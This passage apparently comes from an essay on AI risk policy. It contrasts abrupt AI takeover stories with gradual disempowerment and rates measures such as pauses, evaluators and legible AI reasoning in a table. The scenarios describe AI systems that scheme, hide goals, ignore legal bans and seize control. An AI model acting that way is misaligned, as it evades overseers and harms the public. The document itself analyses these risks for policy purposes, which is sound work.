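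How long that period will last is uncertain. In 2025, Drago and Laine cited a METR trend that put AI almost seven years away from doing month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. If that figure assumed that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, the four-month doubling time since 2024 would shorten the wait to about four years. Drago and Laine expect AI to take longer to become capable of vaguer work that depends on context.

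Better alignment could weaken a check on how states treat their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if governments can control them, would not take bribes, build up power of their own or refuse orders out of conviction. A general who feared that robot soldiers might turn on him would keep human ones, but solving alignment would remove his reason to.

This is a poor argument for leaving AI misaligned. People hand over decisions to AI that seems trustworthy, as Agent-5 does. Misalignment slows the handover only if people notice it, and otherwise they may get both the handover and a takeover. It would be better to decide which roles people should keep before AI can fill them reliably, because the pressure to give them up will grow after that.

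### Rating the measures

These ratings are judgements, and they assume that governments and companies carry out each measure honestly. "Takeover" refers to the two abrupt stories and "gradual" to the two gradual accounts.

| Measure | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing or delaying new models | Helpful in takeover only | People gain time to expose a system like Agent-4, but firms keep replacing staff with existing AI |
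| Outside evaluators inside developers | Helpful in takeover only | They could find evidence of scheming, but an obedient office assistant would pass their checks |
| Plan A | Helpful in both | It weakens the race and limits AI-driven growth, though citizens come to depend on a state dividend |
| AI reasoning and output that people can understand | Helpful in both | People have a better chance of catching hidden plans and of running institutions themselves |
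| People in military and government roles, with their own sources of information | Helpful in both | Agent-5 loses some of its best levers, and the state still needs its citizens |
| Faster courts and legislatures | Helpful in both | They could act on a warning in time and restrain a president with AI staff |
| Defences against pandemics and hacking | Helpful in both | Attacks become harder, and governments have fewer emergencies that justify centralising power |
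| Human review of firing decisions | Helpful in gradual only, slightly | Reviewers catch some errors, but managers can still replace whole departments |
| Ban on AI owning assets or sitting on boards | Helpful in gradual only, slightly | People keep legal control, though they may approve whatever an AI recommends, and U3 would ignore the ban |
| Taxes on AI revenue and public wealth funds | Helpful in gradual only | They protect living standards but take no power away from Agent-5 |
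| Tools that need a person to direct them | Helpful in gradual only, for a time | Some people stay useful for longer, but each employer may need fewer of them |
| Research on aligning whole societies | Helpful in gradual only, if it succeeds | It addresses economies and states that drift away from people, not an AI with hidden goals |
| AI delegates for individuals | Helpful in gradual, harmful in takeover if misaligned | People gain a capable advocate, but a scheming model would gain access to every voter |
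| One supervised AI project | Helpful in takeover, harmful in gradual | Inspectors have one project to watch, but a small group controls the AI that replaces everyone's work |
| Spreading capable AI widely | Helpful in takeover unless AI improves itself very fast, harmful in gradual | A rogue AI faces stronger opponents, but every employer can replace staff sooner |
| Better alignment of AI systems | Helpful in takeover, possibly harmful in gradual | It removes the hidden goals behind a takeover, but gives institutions more reason to rely on AI |
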